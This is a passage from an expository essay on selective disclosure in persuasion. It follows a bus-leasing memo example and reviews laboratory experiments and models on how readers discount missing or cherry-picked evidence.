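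A favorable fact can also backfire because of what it implies about something else. Suppose the supplier offers the town 40% off the electric buses. The discount makes the lease cheaper, but it may also mean that other towns have stopped buying them. The council can infer this from the discount itself, so it doesn't matter whether an analyst selected that fact or the council discovered it alone. Bhui and Gershman's *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* studies the reverse case, in which an unfavorable fact helps, using the car rental company Avis's slogan about being number two. Customers may not hold second place against a company if they think the leader owes its popularity to advertising. When participants read that both companies advertised equally, the share whom the slogan made more likely to choose number two fell by 10 percentage points.

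### A favorable figure that lowers the estimate

The essayist Gwern Branwen has put the argument in statistical terms, using a data point that is favorable but *censored*. Censoring means that the reader knows only that some values lie beyond a limit. If a writer reports only the highest of N figures, x, the reader knows that the other N − 1 are no higher than x.

In the earlier example of running costs on different routes, let θ be the true saving and σ the standard deviation of the normally distributed error in each figure. The likelihood of θ is then proportional to

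φ((x − θ)/σ) × Φ((x − θ)/σ)^(N − 1),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. The first factor comes from the figure in the memo and is highest when θ equals x. The second comes from the hidden figures. It falls as θ rises, because a large true saving would probably have pushed at least one of them above x.

Suppose the council expects a saving of 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and σ is also 5 points. The memo reports a saving of 24% on one route. If the analyst chose that route at random, the council should raise its estimate to 22%. If 24% is the best of ten routes, the council should lower its estimate to about 17%. The estimate would stay at 20% only if the best route showed a saving of about 27.5%.

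This version requires no assumption about what the analyst wants. The council should make the same correction if the recorder saved only the highest figure and erased the rest. The correction depends on how the reported figure was selected, and a writer's stake in the conclusion is just one common reason for it to be the highest.

### A memo with one thin reason

Suppose the bus analyst's memo gives only one reason for the lease, that passengers rated the ride as quieter. The council starts out undecided. It thinks passengers would say this in 60% of good cases and 40% of bad ones, so the reason multiplies the odds of a good case by 1.5. It also thinks a stronger reason would be available in 80% of good cases and 40% of bad ones, whatever passengers say about the noise. The absence of a stronger reason therefore multiplies the odds by 20/60, or one third. Together, the two factors halve the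 odds, so the probability of a good case falls from 50% to 33%.

The second step assumes that the analyst knows about costs and reliability, wants the lease, and puts the best reason first. If the same sentence came from a passenger who had no access to the trial data, the council should ignore the missing reasons and raise its estimate to 60%. The inference is also weaker if the writer might be holding back the strongest reason to avoid looking biased, as some participants in the Stick Contest expected. Holding back is more plausible in a long exchange than in a memo that is the analyst's only chance to persuade the council.

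A weak reason can lower the reader's belief in the conclusion and still be better for the writer than giving no reason. With the same numbers, a council that expected a memo and received one with no reasons should put the probability of a good case at 18%. The analyst therefore gains by mentioning the quieter ride, even though the council is then less favorable than it was before opening the memo.

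That comparison assumes the council expected reasons. If everyone already took the lease for granted, an argument for it might make them wonder who objects. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues found that people who hear a seemingly unnecessary justification infer that the speaker expected disagreement. It also seemed to make the reasons less persuasive, though the evidence for that was less conclusive.

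## Do people allow for missing and selected evidence?

A reader who followed the theory would assume the worst about any visible gap and discount favorable evidence the writer had picked from a larger pool. Economists have tested both responses in laboratory games played for money. The experimenters control what evidence the sender has, so they can work out the best response to each message and compare it with what people do. On average, people adjust in both ways, but too little in each case.

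### Guessing a hidden number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a game that works almost exactly like the earlier example with five grades. The figures here are from the 2018 revision of their 2015 working paper of the same title.

A computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half. The receiver earns 110 units for an exact guess, 90 for a guess that is one off, and 57 for a guess that is two off. The sender earns more when the guess is higher. In equilibrium, as in the bus example, the sender only ever hides a 1.

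The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds with changing partners. One group kept the same roles and got no feedback. A second group also got no feedback but switched roles at random. A third group switched roles and saw the secret number, the guess and their own earnings after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
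|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s that senders reported | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Share of 2s | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Share of 3s | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Share of 4s | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Share of 5s | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders nearly always reported a 4 or a 5, but without feedback they hid more than half of the 2s. When a sender stayed silent, receivers in those two groups guessed about half a point too high on average. Given how senders behaved, the most profitable guess after silence was 1.5. Receivers were still partly skeptical, since someone who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3.

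Senders understood the receivers well. After the last round, senders in the first group said they expected an average guess of 2.27 after silence, close to the actual 2.24. When silence leads to a guess of about 2.24, a sender benefits from hiding a 2 but not a 3, and most senders acted accordingly. Hiding 2s was therefore a sensible response to receivers who were too trusting.

Receivers were worse at estimating how often senders reported a given number. When Jin and colleagues asked the first group what share of 2s senders had reported, the average answer was 27%, well below the true 42%. Receivers also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. Someone who overestimates how often senders hide 3s will guess too high when a sender reports nothing. Switching roles didn't help much. People who had hidden low numbers as senders still guessed too high when someone else hid a low number from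 them.

Misunderstanding the game explains little of this, because receivers guessed almost perfectly when the sender reported the number. In the first group, the average guess was 3.00 after a reported 3 and 3.90 after a reported 4. Low stakes don't seem to be the reason either. In a final task with ten times the usual stakes, receivers in that group fell 9% short of the best expected payoff, which was not significantly different from the 11% in the main rounds. Jin and colleagues also ran a version with numbers from 1 to 10, in which receivers guessed 3.4 on average after silence, while the hidden number averaged 2.6.

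### What feedback changed

The third group's average guess hides a large improvement over the 45 rounds.

| Rounds | Guess after silence, with feedback | Actual number | Guess after silence, no feedback and fixed roles | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.19 | 1.90 | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| 16–30 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 2.21 | 1.78 |
| 31–45 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 2.18 | 1.59 |

With feedback, the error had almost vanished by the last 15 rounds. Receivers who learned they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Senders then had less to gain from hiding a 2 and reported 2s more often, so play moved toward unraveling. Without feedback, the error in the first group was as large at the end as at the beginning.

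The receivers who improved don't seem to have worked out what senders were doing. At the end of the game, the feedback group still thought that senders had reported only 32% of 2s, when the true share was 50%. They may only have learned that low guesses work better when a sender reports nothing.

General information about senders was no substitute for this experience. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed both groups with changing roles how many times senders in their session had reported and hidden each number. These counts were enough to calculate the average hidden number exactly, but guesses in the next five rounds were no better than before.

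So people seem to learn to distrust missing information by repeatedly finding out what was withheld. Jin and colleagues point out that only some products provide this feedback. Anyone who eats a cereal finds out whether it is crunchy, but a diner can't see how clean the kitchen was. A council that leases the buses will learn how they run on cold mornings in the first winter. If it rejects the lease because of a one-sided memo, it may never learn what the memo left out.

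What people learn in one setting may not carry over to another. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018) in which participants had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of possible numbers to a different set.

### A blank next to an answer

In that game, when the sender discloses nothing, the receiver has no reported result to compare with the missing one. On the council's three-heading form, the analyst filled in running costs but left reliability and range blank. The completed heading ought to make the blanks harder to overlook, because a writer who reports one result and not another is clearly making a choice.

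Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested this idea with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half of them played a game much like the one with a single secret number. The other half played a game in which the sender had two independent numbers from 1 to 5 and could disclose both, either one or neither. The receiver guessed both numbers, and one of the two, chosen at random, determined the payoffs. Each group had 30 senders and 30 receivers, who played 50 rounds without feedback. In equilibrium, a sender who discloses only one number must be hiding a 1.

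Senders who had two numbers showed one and hid the other in 37% of rounds. In 78% of those rounds, the number they showed was higher than the one they hid. In about half of them, the hidden number was above 1, contrary to the equilibrium prediction.

| What the receiver saw | Average hidden number | Guess that senders expected | Actual guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, when the sender had one number | 1.79 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
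| Nothing, when the sender had two | 1.91 | 1.97 | 2.56 |
| One of the sender's two numbers | 1.83 | 1.75 | 2.60 |

Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing number when the other number was disclosed, and this seems to have led senders to disclose more. They disclosed 51% of their 2s when they had two numbers, compared with 29% when they had one. But receivers guessed that a missing number was about 2.6 whether or not they could see the other one. They even thought there was a fair chance that the hidden number was higher than the one the sender disclosed. Senders would therefore have earned more by hiding more low numbers.

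Receivers guessed higher with two numbers than with one, but there were only 30 receivers in each group and the difference isn't significant in every version of the analysis. The evidence that receivers didn't become more suspicious is clearer. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated. A council that did this would read the blank under "Reliability" the same way whether or not the analyst had filled in running costs.

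### Concealment in real markets

Businesses also conceal more than the theory of unraveling predicts. Many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and many foods carried no nutrition information until the law required it. Jin and colleagues give both examples. Farina and colleagues cite two studies that found excessive concealment, Mathios (2000) on food labels and Jin and Leslie (2003) on hygiene grade cards.

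Hygiene grades should be a favorable case for unraveling, because inspectors have already graded the restaurant and putting a card on the door costs almost nothing. When a restaurant doesn't display its card, though, the reason unraveling failed is unclear. Customers may infer too little from the missing card, or they may not know that the restaurant has a grade. A restaurant with a good grade might also choose not to display it so that it won't have to explain a missing card after a worse inspection.

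Jin and colleagues describe more direct evidence from the film industry. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios tended to withhold their weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences didn't fully infer that films without early reviews tend to be worse. Some evidence also suggests that markets learn, as the feedback group did. Farina and Leccese cite research on American streetcar companies in the 1890s, which found that disclosure increased with learning.

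### The best of ten balls or fifty

So far the sender has had room to show everything, so there was no need to select. Farina and colleagues added selection, using the urn game whose arithmetic appeared earlier. The sender knows the urn's color and shows up to K of N balls, marked A to D. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more for a higher estimate.

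In the experiment, 414 students at Columbia and New York University each played 30 rounds in a fixed role, in one of six treatments. K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. Both sides knew K and N. The results below are from the last 15 rounds, after people had had time to learn the game.

When senders could show every ball they had (N = K), they showed about two thirds of them (66% with one ball and 63% with three). Some of this withholding is harmless, because in equilibrium a receiver treats a missing ball as a D. But senders who hid every D and nothing else would have shown 78% and 73%, so they must also have hidden some better balls. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, senders showed at least 95% of what they could.

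Senders also chose which balls to show roughly as Milgrom's model predicts. If an A scores 4, a D scores 1 and a missing ball counts as a D, a random ball averages 2.5. With room for three balls, messages averaged 2.3 when the sender had three balls, 3.2 when the sender had ten and 3.5 when the sender had 50. In equilibrium, the averages would have been 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Over half of the senders (56%) followed the equilibrium strategy exactly in at least 80% of the last 15 rounds.

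### How much receivers discount a selected reason

After seeing a single A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average when that was the sender's only ball, and at 0.64 when the sender had chosen it from 50. So they understood that an A means less when it comes from a larger pool. But if all senders had shown their best ball, the right figure for a pool of 50 would have been 0.50.

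Some senders didn't show their best ball, so an A was slightly more informative than it would have been if they all had. Farina and colleagues allow for this by comparing each guess with the share of times the same message actually came from a red urn. The table shows how many percentage points the average guess was above this share.

| What the receiver saw | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the sender had | 5.0 | −3.3 |
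| Nothing, when the sender could have shown everything | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| A full message chosen from 10 balls | 11.6 | 4.7 |
| A full message chosen from 50 balls | 10.1 | 11.3 |

Receivers did best when they saw all the evidence. The estimates of −3.3 and 4.7 are not statistically distinguishable from zero. In most comparisons, receivers made errors of about the same size after silence as after a selected message. Farina and colleagues show that a fixed share of naive receivers could explain both kinds of error.

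Selection caused more error overall than missing evidence because receivers encountered it far more often. When K and N were both 1, only a third of messages were empty. With 10 or 50 balls, nearly every message was full, and nearly every full message was a selection. The treatment with three balls out of ten was an exception. Receivers' average error there, across all messages including incomplete ones, was about 5 points, the same as when the sender had only three balls.

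When the sender showed one ball, receivers marked down a message of a given quality by 19 points if it came from ten balls instead of one. Given how senders behaved, the right markdown was 29 points. Across the four treatments with selection, receivers' markdowns were between 64% and 80% of the right size.

Unlike most participants in the secret-number games, these receivers got full feedback. After every round, they saw the color of the urn and every ball the sender had held. Such feedback had nearly eliminated the error by the last 15 rounds of Jin and colleagues' game, but these receivers were still too optimistic.

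This is probably because the feedback was harder to interpret. A receiver who guesses 3 and finds that the number was 1 knows the guess was too high, but one who says 0.64 and then sees a red urn learns almost nothing about whether 0.50 would have been better. Receivers need many rounds to notice that urns behind an A are yellow more often than they expected. Readers of rationales usually have the same problem, because they can learn little from a single good or bad outcome about whether they gave the reasons too much weight.

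### How much information gets through

Farina and colleagues calculate informativeness, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's response, in three ways. The first assumes both sides play equilibrium strategies. The second uses what senders actually showed but assumes receivers draw the correct conclusions. The third uses the receivers' real guesses.

| K | N | Equilibrium | Actual senders, ideal receivers | Actual senders and receivers |
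|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The equilibrium figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they use the balls that senders drew in the experiment.

In five of the six treatments, senders revealed more information than they would have in equilibrium. The difference was small except with 50 balls, where it was large. But receivers lost so much of this information that, in every treatment except the one with one ball out of 50, they ended up knowing less than they would have in equilibrium.

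Optimism alone can't explain this loss, because adding ten points to every guess wouldn't change the correlation between guesses and the truth. That correlation falls only if receivers respond inconsistently, for instance by giving different guesses after the same message. A reader can therefore go wrong in two separate ways, by trusting selected reasons too much on average and by being erratic about which ones to trust.

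This can cancel the advantage of more informative messages. In the treatments with three balls, the revelation effect raised the information in the messages from 0.73 to 0.82 as N rose from 3 to 10, but the information that receivers absorbed rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, which is not a significant change.

### Senders who would rather not mislead

Much of the extra information came from a minority of senders. Farina and colleagues measured how far each sender's messages fell short of the best available ones, separately for red and yellow urns. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the senders into three groups by these measurements.

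In the treatment with three balls out of 50, 71% of senders behaved much as they would in equilibrium. Another 17% showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, and often showed some of their worst balls instead. The remaining 11% followed no clear pattern. With three balls out of ten, the second group made up 9% of senders.

Farina and colleagues call the second group *deception averse*. Nobody can lie in this game, since every ball is real. But three As from a yellow urn would give the receiver a false impression, and these senders seem to have been unwilling to create one. They earned 51 points a round with 50 balls, compared with 65 for the senders who played close to equilibrium, and 32 points with ten balls, compared with 60.

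A clustering algorithm always produces the number of groups it is set to produce, but Farina and colleagues also found a deception-averse minority when they used two or four groups. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because the same people chose their best balls whenever the urn was red. Their motive is harder to know, because a sender who simply wanted the receiver to earn more would behave in the same way.

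These senders knew the color of the urn for certain, whereas the bus analyst has only ten findings and may sincerely believe the lease is a good idea. Someone who believes the conclusion may not feel that leaving out seven findings is deceptive, so this kind of restraint could be rarer among people who write rationales than it was in the laboratory.

### Too little communication or too much?

Earlier experiments on disclosure generally found that senders communicate less than theory predicts, whereas Farina and colleagues found that they communicate more than it predicts. The findings are compatible because the studies compared senders' behavior with different predictions.

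In the game with one secret number, the receiver learns the number in equilibrium, so any departure from the prediction counts as too little communication. The opposite happens in experiments on cheap talk, where theory often predicts little communication. Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders in such a game revealed more than predicted, and attributed this to a dislike of lying.

In the urn game, the equilibrium lies between these extremes, so messages can be more or less informative than predicted. Some senders hide unfavorable balls, which makes messages less informative, while deception-averse senders make them more informative. These effects nearly canceled out when senders could show all their balls. When senders chose one ball from 50, equilibrium messages would have carried almost no information, so even a minority of restrained senders made messages much more informative than predicted.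 That gap partly reflects how low the prediction was. The most informative messages still came from the treatments where senders could show three balls out of three or ten.

### When the receiver knows the sender's rule

Receivers might correct too little because they aren't sure how selective the sender is, which would be reasonable in a game where some senders are less selective than they could be. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) addressed this by having some receivers face robot persuaders that always followed the same selective rule. The details here are from an earlier version, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2019).

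A project consists of two bins, each equally likely to hold 50 red balls or 50 blue ones. Each red ball is worth one point, so the project is worth 0, 50 or 100 points. The persuader chooses one bin to reveal, and the receiver then decides whether to approve the project. A receiver who approves gives up 10, 40 or 70 points. The persuader earns money only if the receiver approves.

In the first 30 rounds, the persuader chose which bin to reveal without seeing either color. The unseen bin was worth 25 on average, so the expected value was 75 if the revealed bin was red and 25 if it was blue. In the next 30 rounds, the persuader saw the color of one bin before choosing. The profitable strategy was to reveal that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue, and human persuaders did this 84% of the time.

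If the persuader follows this strategy, a blue bin proves that both bins are blue and the project is worthless. A red bin appears in three of the four possible combinations, in which the project is worth 100, 50 and 50, so its expected value after a red bin is 67. A receiver who allows for selection should therefore reject the project in two situations where approval would be right if the persuader had chosen blindly. These are after a blue bin with 10 points at stake and after a red bin with 70 at stake.

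| Share of receivers' decisions that were approvals | Blind choice | Selective choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blue bin, 10 points at stake, human persuader | 60% | 43% |
| Blue bin, 10 points at stake, robot persuader | 88% | 37% |
| Red bin, 70 points at stake, human persuader | 51% | 46% |
| Red bin, 70 points at stake, robot persuader | 65% | 46% |
| Correct share | 100% | 0% |

The drops are significant with robots but not with humans, and this difference comes mostly from the first column. Under selective choice, receivers approved about equally often whether they faced a robot or a human. The difference therefore gives little support to the idea that people reason better when they know the rule, and doubt about the persuader explains little of the remaining error.

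The blue bin is a better test than the red bin, where approving by mistake reduces the expected payoff by only about three points. With a robot persuader, a blue bin proved that the project was worthless, but receivers still gave up 10 points for the project 37% of the time. Some of this was probably ordinary carelessness, since the same group also mistakenly approved 21% of blue bins when the choice was blind and 40 points were at stake.

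The samples were small, with 18 receivers facing humans and 18 facing robots. Everyone also played the blind rounds first, so some may have kept habits that had worked in them.

Degan and colleagues also found that, with 40 points at stake, receivers did better when the persuader chose selectively rather than blindly. A selective persuader shows blue only if both bins are blue, so a receiver who approves whenever the persuader shows red approves exactly the projects worth 50 or 100. A persuader who chooses blindly sometimes shows the blue bin of a project worth 50, and the receiver then rejects a project worth approving. With 70 points at stake, selection hurt receivers because they approved too many projects worth only 50.

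Persuaders did at least as well with selection as without it at every stake. In theory, selection should have hurt them when the stake was 10 or 70, because rational receivers would have become suspicious enough to reject projects they would otherwise have approved. Real receivers weren't that suspicious. A writer with such readers has little reason to give up the freedom to select evidence, even when a rational audience would punish it.

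### What the games leave out

In all these games the message is a number, a color or a letter, and the receiver knows what else the sender could have shown. Someone writing a memo has many more options, such as explaining why a figure is missing, hiding a drawback in a long sentence or using a vague phrase. Vagueness seems to mislead people even in simple games. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011), in which senders with middling information sometimes used vague messages and receivers drew the wrong conclusions from them.

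The experimenters also gave receivers all the background they needed. People in the urn game knew that a yellow urn holds 10% As, so they could in principle calculate how likely a bad case was to produce an A. A council member has no such figure for how often a poor bus saves 30% on running costs. But many readers know enough about the subject to think of objections on their own, which nobody can do with an urn. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

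Receivers also knew how much evidence the sender had, so wrong guesses about the amount can't explain their errors. Readers of a rationale rarely know how much evidence its writer had.

King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) came closer to this situation by running laboratory markets in which the seller of an asset might or might not know its quality. Farina and Leccese report that the results were broadly in line with theory. But the buyers competed in auctions, where the price depends on the highest bids and may not reflect how a typical buyer interpreted the seller's silence. The sellers also had at most a few facts to disclose, so we can learn little from these studies about someone who picks three reasons from an unknown number.

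When reasons have been selected, readers who don't know N probably make a larger error. Receivers who knew that an A was one of 50 balls still put the probability of a red urn at 0.64. A reader who never considers how many balls there were has no reason to put it below 0.82.

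## What happens when some readers take a rationale at face value?

Full disclosure depends on readers being skeptical when a writer omits a result. If some readers aren't, as the experiments suggest, a writer with a poor result can gain by hiding it. Skeptical readers then lose information too, even though their reasoning is sound.

### A council with some naive members

Suppose a bus's reliability score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The council knows that the analyst has a printout of the score, and attaching it is free. A share λ of the council members are naive and guess 0.5 when there is no printout. The others are sophisticated and guess the average score of the buses whose analysts attach no printout. The analyst wants the council's average guess to be as high as possible. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2018) solve a model of this kind in *Spin Doctors*.

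Everyone believes an attached printout, so an analyst who discloses gets a guess equal to the bus's score. Let x* be the score below which analysts stay silent. Sophisticated members then guess x*/2 after silence. An analyst at the cutoff must be indifferent between silence and disclosure, so

λ × 1/2 + (1 − λ) × x*/2 = x*.

Multiplying by two and collecting terms gives λ = (1 + λ)x*, so

x* = λ / (1 + λ).

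If half the members are naive, the cutoff is 1/3. Silent analysts' buses average 1/6, and naive members overestimate them by 1/3.

| Naive share (λ) | Share of analysts who stay silent (x*) | Average hidden score | Naive members' average overestimate | Sophisticated members' typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
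| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The last two columns show what members guess when an analyst stays silent. When naive members are rare, only analysts with very poor scores stay silent, so silence is rare, but a naive member who encounters it makes a large mistake.

The last column shows how naive members affect everyone else. Without them, analysts would disclose every score. With λ at 0.5, a sophisticated member knows only that a silent analyst's bus scores between 0 and 1/3. The guess of 1/6 is right on average but typically off by 0.10. A sophisticated member who wants to keep every bus that scores above 0.25 will wrongly give up a quarter of the silent analysts' buses.

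The cutoff was also 1/3 in the earlier example where a quarter of the recorders failed. There, the silent group averaged 1/3, so the councils were right on average. Here the council's average guess after silence is again 1/3, but the buses in the silent group average only 1/6. Across all buses, the council's average guess is 0.56 when the true average is 0.5. Naive members therefore let writers raise the average belief above the prior, which writers can't do with rational readers.

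Writers can exploit naive members even more with vague statements. In the version of the model where writers can state any true range, Deversi and colleagues show that a writer says the score is "at least" its true value. For instance, a college ranked tenth calls itself a top 10 college. Sophisticated readers assume the score is at the bottom of the range, while naive ones assume it is in the middle. The bus analyst, who knows that 85% of departures ran on cold mornings, would write "at least 85%", which a skeptical member reads as 85% and a naive one as 92.5%.

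When writers can be vague, none of them stays silent, so sophisticated readers learn everything. Naive readers therefore harm sophisticated ones only when writers must give the exact score or nothing. But naive readers themselves do worse when writers can be vague. With λ at 0.5, their average squared error is 0.083 instead of 0.040.

Deversi and colleagues tested both versions with whole numbers from 0 to 5. Senders mostly used vague messages of the predicted form, and naive receivers made fewer mistakes when senders could not be vague. Overall accuracy was the same in both versions in the raw data. After the researchers dropped the 12 of 1,185 observations in which a sender with the highest number had stayed silent, accuracy was significantly better in the version without vague messages.

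### Treating the best finding as a typical one

Naive readers make a different mistake when the writer has selected evidence, giving the best of N findings the weight of a randomly chosen one. In the urn example with room for one finding, a naive reader puts the probability of a good case at 82% after an A and 56% after a B, however many findings the analyst had. The correct probabilities fall as N grows, so the naive reader's error grows.

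| Findings (N) | Overestimate after an A | Overestimate after a B | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 39 | 20 |
| 10 | 21 | 55 | 27 |
| 50 | 32 | 56 | 32 |

The average overestimate levels off at 32 points because no letter is better than an A. If the measurement has no upper limit, the error keeps growing as the number of figures increases. A council that takes the best of ten normally distributed route figures at face value overestimates the saving on running costs by 7.7 percentage points. With 50 routes, it overestimates the saving by 11.2 points.

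Naive readers make silence less informative to sophisticated readers, but they don't have that effect on selected evidence. An analyst with ten findings and room for three would show the best three whether the audience was naive or sophisticated.

Naive readers, who take a rationale at face value, make it more worthwhile for an author to search for reasons. In the earlier example, an author spent 0.12 on average looking for an A. Sophisticated readers learned nothing from the A, so their belief stayed at 0.5 and the search left the author worse off, with 0.38. If all the readers are naive, an A raises their belief to 0.82 and the author ends up with 0.70.

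People make similar mistakes when nobody is trying to persuade them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found in *Everyday Econometricians* that people in an investment game who learned from others' outcomes neglected selection, and that the bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated. This fits the pattern in the table, since good investors leave a more flattering record. Competition also doesn't necessarily protect readers who average whatever they see. Cao and Sun (2026) show in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* that if two opposing advocates can each fill their space with their most extreme items, such a reader's conclusion can stop responding to the truth altogether.

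### Some naive readers, or everyone a little naive?

A rough calculation supports the suggestion by Farina and colleagues that a fixed share of naive receivers explains the errors in the urn experiment. When a sender with 50 balls showed an A, receivers guessed 0.64 on average. A naive receiver would guess 0.82 and a sophisticated one 0.50, so about 44% of receivers would have to be naive. When a sender with one ball showed nothing, receivers' guesses were 10 points too high. If those senders had hidden only Ds, a naive guess of 0.50 would be 32 points too high, so about 31% of receivers would have to be naive. The two shares are fairly close, though neither is precise because senders didn't follow the equilibrium exactly.

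Everyone could instead be partly naive. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe people who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A parameter χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. When such a person sees someone take action a, they think the probability that this person has private information t is

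[(1 − χ) × σ(a | t) / σ(a) + χ] × p(t).

Here p(t) is the prior probability of t, σ(a | t) is how often people with that information take the action, and σ(a) is how often people take it overall. If χ is 0, this is Bayes' rule. If χ is 1, the person learns nothing from the action.

In their example, a car is equally likely to be worthless to both parties or to be worth 3,000 dollars to the buyer and 2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which. The price is fixed at 1,000 dollars, so the seller agrees only if the car is worthless. A buyer with χ = 1 ignores this and expects the car to be worth 1,500 dollars. In general, the buyer expects it to be worth 1,500χ dollars, and so agrees to buy if χ is above two thirds.

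Readers can also take silence at face value. Eyster and Rabin consider politicians who can reveal or conceal something in their past from voters. Cursed voters may not assume the worst about a silent politician, because they think even good politicians conceal things. Politicians with only slightly embarrassing secrets may then keep quiet too.

For the bus score, a cursed reader's estimate after silence is χ × 1/2 + (1 − χ) × x*/2. This is the council's average guess in the first model, with χ in place of λ. An analyst therefore hides the same scores from a council where half the members are completely naive as from one where every member has a χ of 0.5. In the first council, half the members guess 1/2 and half guess 1/6, while in the second everyone guesses 1/3. The hidden scores average 1/6, so only the members of the first council who aren't naive are right on average.

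So individual readers' guesses can show which account is correct, although writers' behavior can't. Deversi and colleagues found strong evidence of two distinct groups of receivers. Eyster and Rabin fitted χ to auctions in which bidders had private estimates of an item's value. With at least four bidders, χ was mostly between 0.4 and 0.9. This shows that bidders neglected what others' bids revealed, but a single χ for a whole auction can't show whether they all did so to the same degree.

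### What you see is all there is

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment on individual reasoning with no persuader. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate their average. Each participant first saw one number and said whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side they had chosen, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

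In one task, the first number was 150, so most people said the average was above 100. The computer then showed 110, 130 and 70. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and the possible numbers below 100 average 70. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 130 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 100. Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would say 115.

The 74 people who faced this problem gave an average estimate of 108. A control group of 38, who also saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, averaged 99. Both groups had the same information, so the nine-point difference came from having to think about numbers that weren't on the screen.

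Enke scored each estimate from 0 for the correct answer to 1 for the average of the visible numbers. Across eight tasks, scores were 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the group with hidden numbers than in the control group. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't help. Individual answers were noisy, and only 53% of participants followed a reasonably consistent rule. Of those, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or didn't correct at all, which suggests that some readers are naive and others sophisticated, rather than all being somewhat naive. The inconsistent participants also neglected hidden numbers, but by different amounts in different tasks, so a strict division into two groups leaves out many people.

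### Why readers get it wrong

A reader can be naive because they don't notice that something is missing, misjudge why the writer left it out, or can't work out what the omission implies. All three problems lead to too much confidence in a one-sided memo, but they need different remedies.

Enke's follow-up experiments suggest that participants often don't think of the hidden numbers at all. When asked directly for the average of numbers above or below 100, almost 80% got it right, so most could do that part of the calculation. A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown lowered the average neglect score from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

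In another version, the computer chose which numbers to show at random, so participants didn't have to correct for selection. They only had to remember that each hidden number was worth 100 on average, but they neglected hidden numbers about as much as before. Enke also made the visible numbers harder to add up while making every hidden number 70. Neglect increased, apparently because the visible numbers took up more of people's attention. A long memo full of figures may have the same effect, leaving readers with less attention for what it omits.

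Failure to notice missing information explains much less in Jin and colleagues' secret-number game, where a receiver who got no number could hardly overlook its absence. Those receivers instead underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s.

Cursed equilibrium doesn't explain all of this. Senders reported about 65% of all numbers, and a cursed receiver's estimate for any one number would be pulled toward that overall rate. Such a receiver would have *overestimated* how often senders reported 2s. So people can misjudge writers in ways that the standard model of naivety doesn't capture. In the Stick Contest, people's responses also depended on what they expected of the speaker.

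Some readers draw the wrong conclusion even when they have the information they need to allow for selective disclosure. In the secret-number game, receivers guessed no better after seeing how often senders had hidden each number. In the experiment by Degan and colleagues, some receivers knew a robot's rule for selective disclosure and still approved projects even though the rule implied they were worthless. Receivers in the urn game noticed the selection but didn't correct for it enough.

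| What goes wrong | What could help readers of the bus memo |
|---|---|
| They don't think about the missing findings | A note at the top that the memo gives three of ten findings |
| They misjudge why those findings are missing | A statement that the analyst wants the lease and picked the strongest three |
| They can't work out what this implies | An estimate of how often a poor bus would supply three reasons this good |

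An experimenter could separate the causes by adding these notes one at a time. If the first note alone lowers readers' confidence to the right level, they had not thought about the gap. If only the third does so, warnings about bias won't be enough. The third note is the hardest to write because its writer has to know how a poor bus usually performs.

### Groups whose members all leave out the same things

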